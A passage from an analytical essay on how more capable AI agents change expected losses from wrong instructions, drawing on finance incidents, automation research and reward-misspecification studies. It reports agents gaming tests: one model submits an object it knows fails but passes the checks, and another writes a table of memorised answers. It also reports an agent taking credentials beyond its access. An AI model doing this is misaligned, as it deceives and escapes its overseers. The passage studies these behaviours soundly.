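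### Loose limits and old exceptions

Many limits fail because they are set far above any normal amount. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a limit of 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so the limit was about 63 times the normal daily volume. Other limits at Merrill Lynch were as high as 25 million shares, and the firm cut them to 50,000 after the investigation began. Its orders disrupted the market at least 15 times in under two years, and two stocks briefly fell 99%.

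People complain whenever a tight limit stops a legitimate order, but nobody complains about a loose one until it fails. Basing the limit on past work helps. The mail-order shop had 400 late parcels in November, so a limit of 1,000 credits would rarely interrupt a correct job and would reduce the exposure from £800,000 to £20,000.

Exceptions gradually weaken even sensible limits. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup traders made about 985 changes to a size limit in a system that quoted prices to clients, including 31 increases. The PRA found that none of these changes had the required approval and that the traders did not know they needed it. A reasonable temporary change to Citigroup's price threshold was also left in place for two years. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the US brokers' own regulator, lists the failure to reverse temporary increases among the faults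 FINRA finds at other firms, and recommends regularly testing whether the limits still block anything.

Such tests matter because a limit can stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021, Citigroup staff switched off a check that duplicated one elsewhere, and a software bug switched off several others with it. That May, a program began sending about 600 orders a second for a single stock and generated more than a million before staff stopped it. The exchange noticed the problem first, because Citigroup's monitoring relied on alerts from a check that was no longer running.

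A limit may also cover one route and miss another, as at Railway. FINRA's *Market Access Controls* describes firms that installed limits and then added new trading systems that the limits did not cover. An operator who gives an agent a second way to reach the ledger needs to apply the same limit to that route, preferably by building the limit into the ledger.

If every limit is made stricter, people avoid the protected system. In a study of newborn care, *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, nurses ran 11–16% of infusions without the dose limits, and staff said the pumps' list of fluids left out many that they used. A limit needs a legitimate way to make exceptions. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes hospital software that blocks a dangerous order until the doctor takes a further step, such as consulting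 a pharmacist. This allows urgent treatment while involving somebody who didn't write the order.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Delayed deletion and backups don't help with disclosure. After an agent's bad advice exposed data to Meta's staff, the company could revoke access, but anyone who had read the data would still know what it contained.

Suppose the mail-order shop's manager tells an agent to send a courier the list of late parcels but attaches the file of all 40,000 customers. The shop needs a limit on the number of customer records that can leave in a message, or a login that can't open the full file. A limit of ten emails a day doesn't help, because one email contains every name, and neither does a backup, because the shop hasn't lost any data. Holding outgoing mail for 15 minutes would help only if the manager noticed the mistake and cancelled the email in that time.

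Payments are only partly reversible. The shop can cancel a credit that a customer hasn't used, but a customer who has already spent the £20 may reasonably object to losing it. A delay before credits become usable would protect the shop better than a plan to recover them afterwards.

### Limits that hold as agents become more able

A limit on amounts that is enforced by another system should hold best. If the ledger accepts at most 1,000 credits a month and the agent has no authority to change that number, a more capable agent carrying out a wrong instruction still can't issue more than that. The same applies to AWS's minimum capacity and to a backup kept with another company under a separate login.

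Limits measured in time weaken as agents become faster, because a faster agent can do much more work within, say, a 48-hour recovery period. Restoring one deleted volume may remain simple, but reversing two days of changes across many ledgers is harder because staff and other programs will have built later work on some of those changes. Checkpoints after a set number of changes avoid part of this problem.

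An automatic halt that responds to signs of trouble, such as error messages, may also become less useful. A capable agent with a wrong customer list will probably issue all the credits without producing an error message, just as Atlassian's script deleted sites without setting off an alarm. A halt based on the total number of credits would still work.

Permissions are a strong limit when the agent's login lacks the authority to do the damage, but not when the operator relies on the agent not to use other credentials, as PocketOS did. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point recommends giving each agent its own account with the fewest permissions it needs. The operator also has to restrict or remove any other credentials stored where the agent works.

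An instruction such as "never issue more than 1,000 credits" works only if the agent remembers it and chooses to comply, so it is not a hard limit. A limit in the ledger can also stop being a hard limit if the operator later asks the agent to manage the ledger's settings. More capable agents are likely to get such administrative work, so operators need to keep the authority to change limits separate from the authority to do the job.

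## When greater capability raises losses and when it lowers them

Replacing an agent with a more capable one often changes two numbers at once. The new agent misses fewer wrong instructions, but each miss may cost more, because the operator lets it work faster, reach more systems and go longer between checks. The expected loss per wrong instruction is the product of the two:

expected loss = miss rate × average loss after a miss

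Write m for the miss rate and S for the average loss after a miss, with 1 for the old agent and 2 for the new one. The expected loss rises if m₂ × S₂ is greater than m₁ × S₁, which is the same as

S₂ ÷ S₁ > m₁ ÷ m₂

Losses therefore rise with capability when the loss after a miss grows by a larger factor than the miss rate shrinks. Comparing percentage changes is accurate enough for small improvements but not for large ones. If the miss rate falls by 80%, it has shrunk by a factor of five, so losses rise only if the loss after a miss grows by more than 400%.

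Suppose a firm's old agent misses half of all wrong instructions and each miss costs $30,000. The expected loss per wrong instruction is $15,000. The new agent misses only 10%, but each miss costs $300,000. By the earlier loss formula, the loss per miss would rise that much if the new agent worked ten times as fast and took just as long to stop. The expected loss doubles to $30,000 because the loss per miss rises tenfold while the miss rate falls only fivefold. If the firm had capped the loss from each miss at $100,000, the expected loss would have fallen to $10,000. With a cap of $150,000, the two agents would have the same expected loss.

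A cap also changes the effect of later upgrades. In the next table, each new agent halves the miss rate and triples the loss after a miss.

| Agent | Miss rate | Loss after a miss, no cap | Expected loss, no cap | Expected loss, $100,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | $30,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Second | 25% | $90,000 | $22,500 | $22,500 |
| Third | 12.5% | $270,000 | $33,750 | $12,500 |
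| Fourth | 6.25% | $810,000 | $50,625 | $6,250 |

With the cap, the second agent is worse than the first, but the third and fourth are better than either. Once the loss from a miss reaches the cap, it can't grow any further, so every further fall in the miss rate reduces losses. An operator who judged by the first upgrade alone would wrongly expect the next one to increase losses too.

### When only the cheap mistakes disappear

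Even if the operator changes nothing, the average incident can also become more severe. Suppose a firm issues 100 wrong instructions, of which 90 contain an obvious error that costs $1,000 and 10 contain a subtle error that costs $100,000. If its agent misses all of them, the firm loses $1.09 million, an average of $10,900 per incident. If a better agent catches every obvious error and half of the subtle ones, the firm loses $500,000 in five incidents, an average of $100,000.

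The total loss has more than halved, while the average loss per mistake has risen ninefold. No single mistake does more damage than before. The average rose because it no longer includes the less damaging mistakes, so a run of more severe incidents doesn't show that agents have become more dangerous.

This selection effect is well studied in forest management. Firefighters put out mild fires easily, so the fires that escape them tend to burn in extreme weather. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, simulated thousands of fires and varied only the level of suppression. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 4% of the burned area with no suppression and 91% with maximum suppression, although maximum suppression reduced the total area burned.

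The opposite can also happen. In another scenario, crews put more effort into intense fires than mild ones, and the remaining fires were mostly less severe. An agent that is good at spotting amounts far outside the normal range would have a similar effect. If it caught all 10 expensive errors and half of the cheap ones, the firm would have 45 incidents at $1,000 each. The direction of the effect therefore depends on whether expensive mistakes are harder to spot than cheap ones. A £20,000 credit for a late parcel is expensive but obvious, while a false statement that a live ledger is a test copy could be expensive and hard to spot.

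Some evidence suggests that people find severe failures harder to notice. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users to rate 23 kinds of agent failure. Users rated the more severe kinds as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing. But people who had experienced a failure rated it as milder and easier to notice than did people who had only imagined it, so unfamiliarity may account for part of the pattern. The ratings also describe what users expect to notice when an agent misbehaves, and an agent checking its operator's orders may find different errors hard to notice.

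If expensive mistakes are harder to catch, an operator who uses the average cost of all mistakes can badly underestimate the expected loss. The better agent's expected loss is $5,000 per wrong instruction, because the five mistakes it misses out of 100 are all expensive. Multiplying its 5% miss rate by the $10,900 average cost of all 100 mistakes gives only $545. The formula works only if S is the average cost of the mistakes the agent misses.

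Two Federal Reserve researchers, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), also describe how multiplying averages can understate expected harm. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* breaks that harm into the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius", meaning how much the action can reach. In their illustrative simulation of a customer-service agent, multiplying the three averages gives a loss of $838 per session, but the true average is $1,775 because an attacker makes all three factors worse together. A wrong instruction can do this without an attacker. If the operator tells the agent that the live ledger is a test copy, the agent is less likely to object, nobody is watching, and any errors damage real records.

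Public records of AI incidents could reflect selection, greater danger or both. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, an index of incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of usage grew about four and a half times a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over those two years. The worst cases became more serious over a similar period, from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

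Selection would produce that pattern, but the larger number of incidents could explain it more simply. With four times as many incidents, the worst one will usually be more severe, even if the typical incident hasn't changed. The index also mixes misuse with harmful answers, few of which began with an operator's mistake, and Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

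### Fewer visible errors, more access

Firefighting also has a slower side effect, which Kreider and colleagues keep separate from selection. Wood that doesn't burn this year accumulates and feeds a later fire. Similarly, an agent that stops making visible mistakes accumulates access. The operator sees a clean record, concludes that the agent is reliable, connects it to more systems and checks it less. The next mistake that gets through then does more damage than it would have done a year earlier.

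Researchers noticed the first half of this process in aircraft. In *Cockpit Automation* (1985), Earl Wiener (not the Norbert Wiener of the bottle factory) warned that equipment had become so dependable that pilots might be unable to monitor it effectively. One of his aphorisms, listed on a pilots' forum among *Weiner's Laws*, is that digital devices "tune out small errors while creating opportunities for large errors".

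A single success by an AI agent may be enough to make people less careful. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect and sometimes an obvious failure. Right after an obvious failure, people found and fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came in between, they did so in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

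In the same study, people fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Vigilance can therefore improve when people learn what they missed. An operator who doesn't notice that an agent has carried out a wrong instruction gets no such feedback, and confidence is a poor guide to whether something was missed. In 79% of the rated tasks where people failed to fix the hidden defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

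A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose one in 100 of the mail-order shop's lists is wrong, and the shop runs one job a month with nobody checking. An agent that misses half of the wrong lists has a 94% chance of a year without an incident, and one that misses 10% has a 99% chance, so a clean year hardly helps the manager tell which agent the shop has. To be 95% confident that fewer than one job in 1,000 goes wrong, the manager would need about 3,000 consecutive jobs without an incident, which would take 250 years. The manager could learn more quickly by putting some deliberately wrong lists into a test copy of the system and counting how many the agent questions.

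Counting a reviewer's catches can mislead the operator in a similar way. Suppose that, in the example of the 100 mistakes, a human reviewer catches every obvious error and 40% of the subtle ones. When checking the work of the agent that misses everything, the reviewer catches 94 mistakes and saves $490,000. The better agent leaves only five mistakes, and the reviewer catches two. A manager who counts catches will see a 98% fall and may abolish a job that still saves $200,000.

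This calculation assumes that the reviewer is as good at finding the mistakes the agent misses as other subtle ones. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues more generally that safety depends on the chance that the person and the AI both fail, so a second check helps most when they tend to make different errors. A reviewer who misses every mistake the agent misses would save nothing. A reviewer who catches only two mistakes a year may also stop looking for them.

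Flood protection shows how trust can raise the damage from an extreme event even when each decision is sensible. *The safe development paradox* (Haer, Husby and colleagues, 2020) simulates the European Union with governments that build dikes and households that decide whether to protect their own homes. Higher dikes can lower the average annual damage but raise the damage from an extreme flood, because more people move in behind the dikes and fewer flood-proof their houses. The model assumes, in line with earlier research, that households worry too much just after a flood and too little after several quiet years. Policies that encouraged flood-proofing largely counteracted the effect. The equivalent for an agent would be a limit in each ledger that stays in place however good the agent's record becomes.

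### Is the agent responsible, or the operator?

An obvious reply is that none of this is the agent's doing. Somebody chose to widen its access and remove the checks. The example of the firm's two agents supports this if the change of agent and the change of access happen separately:

| Expected loss per wrong instruction | $30,000 lost per miss | $300,000 lost per miss |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent, misses 50% | $15,000 | $150,000 |
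| New agent, misses 10% | $3,000 | $30,000 |

At either level of access, a wrong instruction causes a fifth as much loss with the new agent as with the old one. Installing the new agent reduced the loss per wrong instruction by $12,000, but then giving it wider access added $27,000. On this reading, the net increase came from how the agent was deployed, since its greater capability reduced the loss.

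*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* similarly attributes the form of the failures in its 695 incidents less to the model's competence than to how much the agent did between points of user involvement, whether the user was involved before the step that mattered, and whether anybody could undo the result. That supports the claim that these choices matter, but a collection of failures can't show how many a more competent model would have avoided.

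The opposing argument is that operators respond to capability so predictably that the two changes should be considered together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes people moving from approving each action, to watching a stream of actions, to reading a summary afterwards. This happens partly because of complacency and partly because of speed. If an agent repairs a security flaw in seconds, a person who must approve the repair becomes a bottleneck, and the operator is under pressure to remove the approval step.

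*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that using AI systems wears down people's ability to oversee them. It cites research in which users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy, and preferred models that flattered them. If so, a more articulate agent could weaken human oversight without anyone deciding to reduce it. Most of this evidence comes from people reading chatbots' answers, so it may not apply fully to people supervising an agent's actions.

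Anthropic's data on Claude Code fit both readings. Experienced users skip approvals more often than newcomers, which looks like growing trust, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Both groups may use the same model, so experience must explain at least part of the difference.

The deployment reading seems right about the remedy, since an operator can install a better agent without changing its access. It is less useful for predicting losses, because a forecaster has to estimate what operators will actually do. An agent that finds its own way to wider access, as the PocketOS agent did, is an exception, because the loss after a miss then rises without any decision by the operator.

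Wider access can still be worthwhile. If one instruction in 1,000 is wrong, the extra $27,000 lost per wrong instruction averages $27 across all instructions. If wider access also saves $40 of staff time per instruction, the firm gains $13 on each one, even though its expected loss is ten times higher than it would be with narrower access. Many operators who accept larger losses may be making this trade, knowingly or not. The calculation goes wrong when they know the saving exactly but have only a clean record from which to estimate the added loss.

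*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models a project that an operator can hand to a cheap AI controller and later return to a costly but reliable person. Each incident makes further incidents more likely for a time, so the operator takes control back when enough risk has built up. This rule is sensible for failures that people can see, but an agent that quietly carries out a wrong instruction adds to the damage without giving the operator any reason to step in.

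### More work for agents

Better agents also get more work, and some of the additional instructions will be wrong. With the $100,000 cap, the new agent cut the expected loss per wrong instruction from $15,000 to $10,000. The firm's total expected loss still rises if it issues more than 1.5 times as many wrong instructions as before.

Growth of that size is easy to imagine. Mittal and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which users delegated a whole task in 27% of Claude Code interactions in January 2025 and 39% that August. That share rose by 44% in seven months, and the number of delegated tasks would have risen by more if total interactions also grew.

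The tasks may also be getting larger. Mittal and colleagues sorted agent failures that users had reported on Reddit. Over 18 months, the share in which an agent disobeyed or strayed from its instructions fell from 31% to 21%, and a growing share involved agents that stopped too early or used up time and money without progress. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents became better at following instructions and users responded by giving them bigger jobs. But these are shares of a total, so when one kind of complaint becomes rarer, the shares of the others rise even if those are no more common.

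Trust may also increase the share of instructions that are wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 people before their experiment. One of them wrote long prompts when thinking about a task and short, vague ones when not. A vague prompt is more likely to leave out a limit. A capable agent can fill some of those gaps from the files it reads, so losses could rise or fall.

Higher losses from agents don't necessarily raise the firm's total losses, because people make mistakes too. If a clerk would have lost $2,400 on the same wrong instruction, giving the work to an agent with an expected loss of $10,000 adds $7,600. A fair comparison would also subtract the clerk's wages from that increase. If the agent is doing work that nobody did before, the whole $10,000 is new.

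### A floor under the miss rate and a ceiling on the loss

Even the most capable agent will miss mistakes that leave no evidence, such as £20 typed instead of £15. If 5% of the firm's wrong instructions are like this, greater capability can cut the miss rate at most tenfold, from 50% to 5%. If the loss after a miss grows more than tenfold, the firm ends up worse off than it was with the first agent.

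A cap on exposure limits growth on the other side. With a floor of 5% under the miss rate, the expected loss in the long run can't exceed

share of undetectable mistakes × exposure

With the $100,000 cap, that is $5,000, well below the first agent's $15,000. The two are equal at an exposure of $300,000. Below that exposure, agents that catch every detectable mistake must cost the firm less than the first agent did, however fast they work and however rarely anyone checks them. Above it, the result depends on how the firm uses them. If written policies gave the agent enough evidence to lower the floor to 1%, the threshold would rise to $1.5 million.

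Circumstances therefore raise or lower the losses from a capable agent by changing one of these two quantities.

| | Losses tend to rise | Losses tend to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the mistake | Only the operator could recognise it | Records that the agent reads contradict the order |
| The action | Nobody can undo it | Staff can restore the earlier state cheaply |
| Exposure | Nothing limits it except the agent's access | Another system enforces a cap |
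| Permissions | One login, or many copies, can reach everything | Each task has its own narrow login |
| Checkpoints | The operator removes them after a run of clean jobs | The operator removes them after the agent catches planted mistakes |

The outcome depends on the rows in combination. An undetectable mistake does little harm if the ledger accepts only a few credits, and an irreversible action is less worrying if a person must approve it first. Bad conditions also make one another worse. A shared login lets a local mistake become general, and if the action is irreversible, noticing the mistake quickly does not undo it. The operator may also have removed the only check before the action because the agent had never needed that check.

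### Why a lower average may not be good enough

The comparison so far has used averages, which suit a firm that can absorb any single loss. Suppose a smaller firm issues one wrong instruction a year and has $400,000 in reserve. Its present agent misses half of them, at $30,000 each, so the firm loses an average of $15,000 a year and never more than $30,000. A better agent would miss only 1%, but with the access it needs, each miss would cost $1 million. The average loss would fall to $10,000 a year, but over 20 years the firm would have an 18% chance of a loss that bankrupts it, up from zero with its present agent.

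The owner can reasonably refuse the better agent. The average applies to 100 such firms taken together, which save $500,000 a year with the better agent while about one of them fails. The firm that fails doesn't receive the savings of the other 99, and it loses the savings it would have made in later years. A large bank facing the same figures should take the better agent, since losing $1 million wouldn't endanger it.

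Insurance could in principle let the small firm behave like the large bank. If an insurer covered the better agent for less than $15,000 a year, the firm would be better off switching. But Trout and colleagues point out that an insurer needs far more capital when losses vary more, even if the average loss is the same, and the customer pays for that in the premium. Insurers also rely on their customers having accidents at different times, but more than 80% of deployments depend on three companies' models. If 100 insured firms use the same model and it fails for all of them in the same week, the insurer faces $100 million in claims instead of the $1 million it expected for the year.

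Money can't repair some losses. Nagaraj and Lee explain that banks allow for average losses in their prices and provisions, and hold capital against losses far above the average. Capital works because money can replace lost money, but it can't retrieve a customer file that an agent has sent to a stranger. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention works against irreversible harm. Their proof assumes that human review can't intercept the irreversible action. That is true if the review consists of reading a summary afterwards. An approval step that holds the message back until someone has read it can intercept the action, although that person may miss the mistake and approve it.

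Older safety-critical industries limit the worst outcomes separately from the average. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that nuclear regulators require several layers of defence rather than judging safety by expected outcomes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines safety as keeping harm bounded even when a system fails, and cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. That target still accepts a small chance of catastrophe. Rejecting every change that makes the worst possible outcome worse would rule out nearly every useful tool, including the firm's first agent.

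For most firms, capping exposure is better than refusing the upgrade. If the small firm could limit its exposure to $300,000, the better agent would cost an average of $3,000 a year, a fifth of what the present one costs, and the firm would still have $100,000 in reserve after a single miss. The cap would have to cover all copies of the agent together. If the better agent is useful only with access to the full $1 million, the owner has to decide whether the extra work it could do is worth the risk of losing the firm.

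## What studies of automation and of AI agents show about the balance

To find out whether a better agent raises or lowers losses, a researcher would have to measure how often each agent misses a wrong instruction and how much damage each miss does. Each existing study covers only part of this. Psychologists have tested what happens when people rely on a machine that then fails, and computer scientists have trained weak and strong programs on the same faulty goal.

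### Automation that helps until it fails

Researchers who study people and machines predict that as a machine takes over more of a task, routine performance improves but performance after a failure gets worse. They call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the main evidence for it, a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, of 18 studies.

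Each study compared at least two degrees of automation. A task runs through four steps, which are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation is higher if the machine does more of a given step or takes over a later one. An agent that lists a shop's late parcels and issues the credits has a higher degree of automation than a program that only lists the parcels.

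The studies measured performance in different ways, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each study and calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. Tau is +1 if more automation always went with a higher score and −1 if it always went with a lower one.

| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
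| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what the system was doing | 11 | −0.29 |

The pattern was stronger in six studies where the more automated system chose or carried out actions and the less automated one only supplied information. In those studies, the correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. But only two of the six seem to have measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 could easily change with more data.

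These correlations show the direction and consistency of an effect, but not its size. They also leave out how often the automation fails, which determines whether more automation is worthwhile. If more automation gains a firm $10 on every routine job and costs it an extra $5,000 at every failure, the firm gains overall if fewer than about 1 job in 500 fails.

The failures in these experiments also differed from a wrong instruction. When the automation stopped working, a person had to do the task by hand and so at least knew that something had happened, whereas an agent with the wrong customer list keeps working smoothly. The meta-analysis is decent evidence that people respond worse to a failure when a machine has been doing more of the work, which is relevant to how long it takes to stop an agent. It provides no evidence about more intelligent machines, because the studies varied how much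 the machine did, not how well it understood the task.

### Do professionals show the same effect?

Jamieson and Skraaning objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 studies had tested anyone other than students. More automation went with better routine performance in the study of airline pilots and worse performance in the study of military personnel, who were doing a task outside their expertise. The other two studies found no relationship.

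Only one of the four studies, which tested air traffic controllers, measured what happened after the automation failed, and it found no effect. So the objection mainly shows that hardly any studies had tested how professionals perform after automation fails, which is the situation that matters most.

Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear plant's control room, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Contrary to the prediction, the crews' awareness rose with more automation. The experiment found no effect on workload or performance after a failure.

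Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve in the plant stuck open while the computer support kept working. A tool designed to help with faults should help with a stuck valve. They added that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't have shown a trade-off, and that its test of awareness asked crews which readings were important rather than what the readings were. With eight crews in each condition, it might also have missed a real effect. The crews reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning answered these criticisms in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

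The point about the valve seems right, so the experiment did not test what happens when automation fails. That may make it more relevant to AI agents. In the rebuilt Replit incident, too, the fault was in the shared database, not in the agent. If automation can help people see such faults, more of it could reduce losses. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still an open question whether the lumberjack effect holds among professionals.

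Ordinary users may be more vulnerable than nuclear crews. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes a study at Macquarie University in which people using automated driving recognised hazards more slowly than people driving by hand and overestimated how aware and ready they were. However, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and performance, so reduced awareness is a warning sign but does not measure the resulting loss.

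None of this is certain to carry over to AI agents. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) note in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* that researchers established the classic effects with people trained in one limited task. Generative AI takes over every step at once, in any field, for people with no training. The effects could be weaker, stronger or different in kind.

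### Stronger programs with the wrong objective

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) is the most direct test of whether ability makes a mistaken order more harmful, though its programs were much simpler than today's agents. They were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a score. The study used four simulations: motorway traffic, pandemic policy, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For these, the researchers wrote nine scoring rules that differed from what a designer would want, trained programs on the faulty rules, and then measured how well the programs did what the designer wanted.

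The faulty rules resemble wrong instructions. Some gave one consideration too little weight, like typing a wrong value. Others replaced the real aim with a similar one, such as average speed instead of commuting time. One covered traffic on only part of the road.

Pan and colleagues varied the program's ability mainly by enlarging its neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. The larger networks generally did better on the faulty score, but in five of the nine cases the true result got worse.

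In one traffic simulation, a neural network controlled a car joining a motorway, with the objective of maximising the average speed of all traffic. Small networks let the car join, which slightly slowed the vehicles behind it. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, and the many cars already on the motorway kept up their speed. This met the objective better because the average speed rose, but the car's passengers were stranded and the average commute became longer.

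In four of the five cases, three in traffic and one in the pandemic simulation, the true result dropped sharply when the program passed a certain size and switched to a different strategy. An operator who had tested only smaller networks would have had no warning. Checking that the faulty score and the true one usually rose together would not have helped either, because in most cases they still did. Pan and colleagues also tested programs that compare a new strategy with a trusted one and flag large differences. Each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

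The fifth case, the insulin treatment, worsened gradually. Larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk, which the score measured, but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more overall. This is a worse result only for a patient who cares more about the bill than about the risk.

Kinds of ability other than size could also do harm. Longer training on one of the game's faulty scores improved the true result at first and then damaged it. Finer control over the cars also lowered the true result in traffic. Better information, in the form of more testing for infection, lowered it slightly in the pandemic simulation.

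Greater ability sometimes helped. In another version of the game, the networks were rewarded for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true aim was the ordinary game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so they generally did better on both measures.

These results complicate the claim that an upgrade without wider access reduces the expected loss from a wrong instruction. The larger networks had the same controls as the smaller ones, yet they did more harm in five cases because they pursued the wrong goal more effectively. Greater ability alone can therefore increase the loss after a miss. But the programs could not question the score, read a policy or ask anyone, so their miss rate was always 100%. With the miss rate fixed, any increase in the loss after a miss raises the expected loss. A language model, by contrast,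 might notice that leaving a car on the slip road defeats the purpose of managing traffic.

### What happens with language models

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found a similar rise and fall in language models that write code. They rewarded a model for passing an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes, and used a complete set to measure whether its programs worked. The pass rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% after about 100 training steps and then fell to 12%. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the same general pattern, in which the score tracks real quality early in training and later diverges from it.

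The model's written reasoning changed too. On one task, it first sorted a list honestly. Later it created an object that compares as equal to anything, and described this as a legitimate solution. By step 140 it wrote that the object did not solve the problem, but submitted it because it would pass the tests. When Beigi and colleagues closed some of the loopholes, training led the model to use the others.

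Noticing more did not lower this model's miss rate. But the result is narrower than it may seem, because more training on a faulty score is one way to make a model better at pursuing that score, which is different from making it more capable in general.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a test of finished coding agents, suggests the opposite. It gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data reader to an entire operating system kernel. Each agent received a written specification and visible tests that checked features one at a time. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and grouping separately, while a hidden test used both in one query.

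Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but they did worse on the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised answers instead of a compiler. The gap between visible and hidden results was smaller for models that scored higher on a general-knowledge exam, but even the strongest had one.

The most likely reason the studies disagree is that their models had different evidence of the real aim. Zhao and colleagues gave their agents a specification of what the finished program had to do, and a stronger model can make better use of it. The programs in Pan and colleagues' simulations had no information about what the designer wanted. Beigi and colleagues' model could read the problem, but its training rewarded it for exploiting the loopholes. Greater ability seems to help when a model has evidence of the real aim and training has not taught it to disregard that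 evidence.

Part of the trend in SpecBench may simply reflect weak models' limited programming ability, rather than a failure to see past misleading instructions. A weak model can understand what the operator wants and still fail the hidden tests because it can't build a program whose parts work together. The operator gets a broken program in either case.

In the same benchmark, the gap in the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program. The worst gap was 21 points in tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points in tasks of over 25,000 lines. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it predicts the gap only loosely. Still, a firm that buys a stronger model and then gives it a program ten times as large could end up with worse failures than before. The balance depends on how much larger tasks become when firms upgrade,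 which Zhao and colleagues did not study.

### Surveys and reviews of real software work

DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys technology workers every year about their use of AI and their team's results. In 2024, more AI use was associated with slightly slower delivery and less stable software. In 2025, when nearly 5,000 people responded, it was associated with faster delivery but still with more instability, meaning changes that fail or need unplanned repairs.

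That combination would appear if AI helps teams produce changes faster than they can check them, but also if ambitious teams both adopt AI early and release riskier changes. The same people report their AI use and their results, so someone enthusiastic about AI may overestimate how fast the team has become. Instability measures how often changes go wrong, not how much damage they do. A team could have twice as many failed changes and less damage overall if it reversed each one within a minute.

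The surveys also do not compare a weaker model with a stronger one under the same rules. Between 2024 and 2025 the models improved, but developers also gained experience and began giving them larger jobs. Any of these could explain the change in delivery speed.

Amazon's March 2026 review of outages that press reports had linked to AI-assisted changes gives more detail about causes but covers very few cases. In the outage that Amazon traced to an outdated internal wiki, AI gave the bad advice but a person made the change. The term "AI-assisted" can cover very different amounts of autonomy, including code that an agent wrote and installed by itself, code that a person checked, and advice that a person acted on.

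Amazon has a commercial reason to play down its tools' role, and a headline about a rogue AI attracts more readers than one about an old wiki. Even a candid review would be weak evidence on the balance, because a review of failures leaves out the changes that went well and so can't provide a failure rate.

### Why incident counts cannot settle the question

Wang and colleagues' count of incidents without an attacker has risen steeply, to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Very different situations could produce the same 77 reports, so the rise alone doesn't establish that more capable agents do more damage.

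Suppose that agents carried out 770 wrong instructions and one in ten of those became public. The public record would contain 77 cases whether operators had issued 1,000 wrong instructions or 10,000, but the miss rate would be 77% with 1,000 and 7.7% with 10,000.

The share of incidents that become public can change too. If journalists reported one case in five instead of one in ten, the count would double with no change in the agents. Journalists also prefer dramatic cases, so they are more likely to report a deleted database than 300 wrong credits, even if the credits cost more.

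Counting incidents also gives the same weight to one that wastes an afternoon as to one that destroys a company. Few reports include a figure for the loss, and those figures are hard to compare because some cover only direct costs while others include lost business. Without comparable loss figures, it is impossible to tell whether incidents are becoming more or less severe.

Finally, a report can give the wrong cause, as with the Swedish television show. This hardly affects the total, but it matters a great deal when separating wrong instructions from disobedient agents. A firm that loses its data has reason to blame the agent, while the agent's seller has reason to blame the firm's settings.

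### How direct each kind of evidence is

The best evidence on the miss rate comes from the rebuilt incidents, in which different models faced the same hazard with the same access. Pan and colleagues provide the best evidence on how ability affects the loss after a miss.

| Evidence | What varies | What it measures | How directly it tests the balance |
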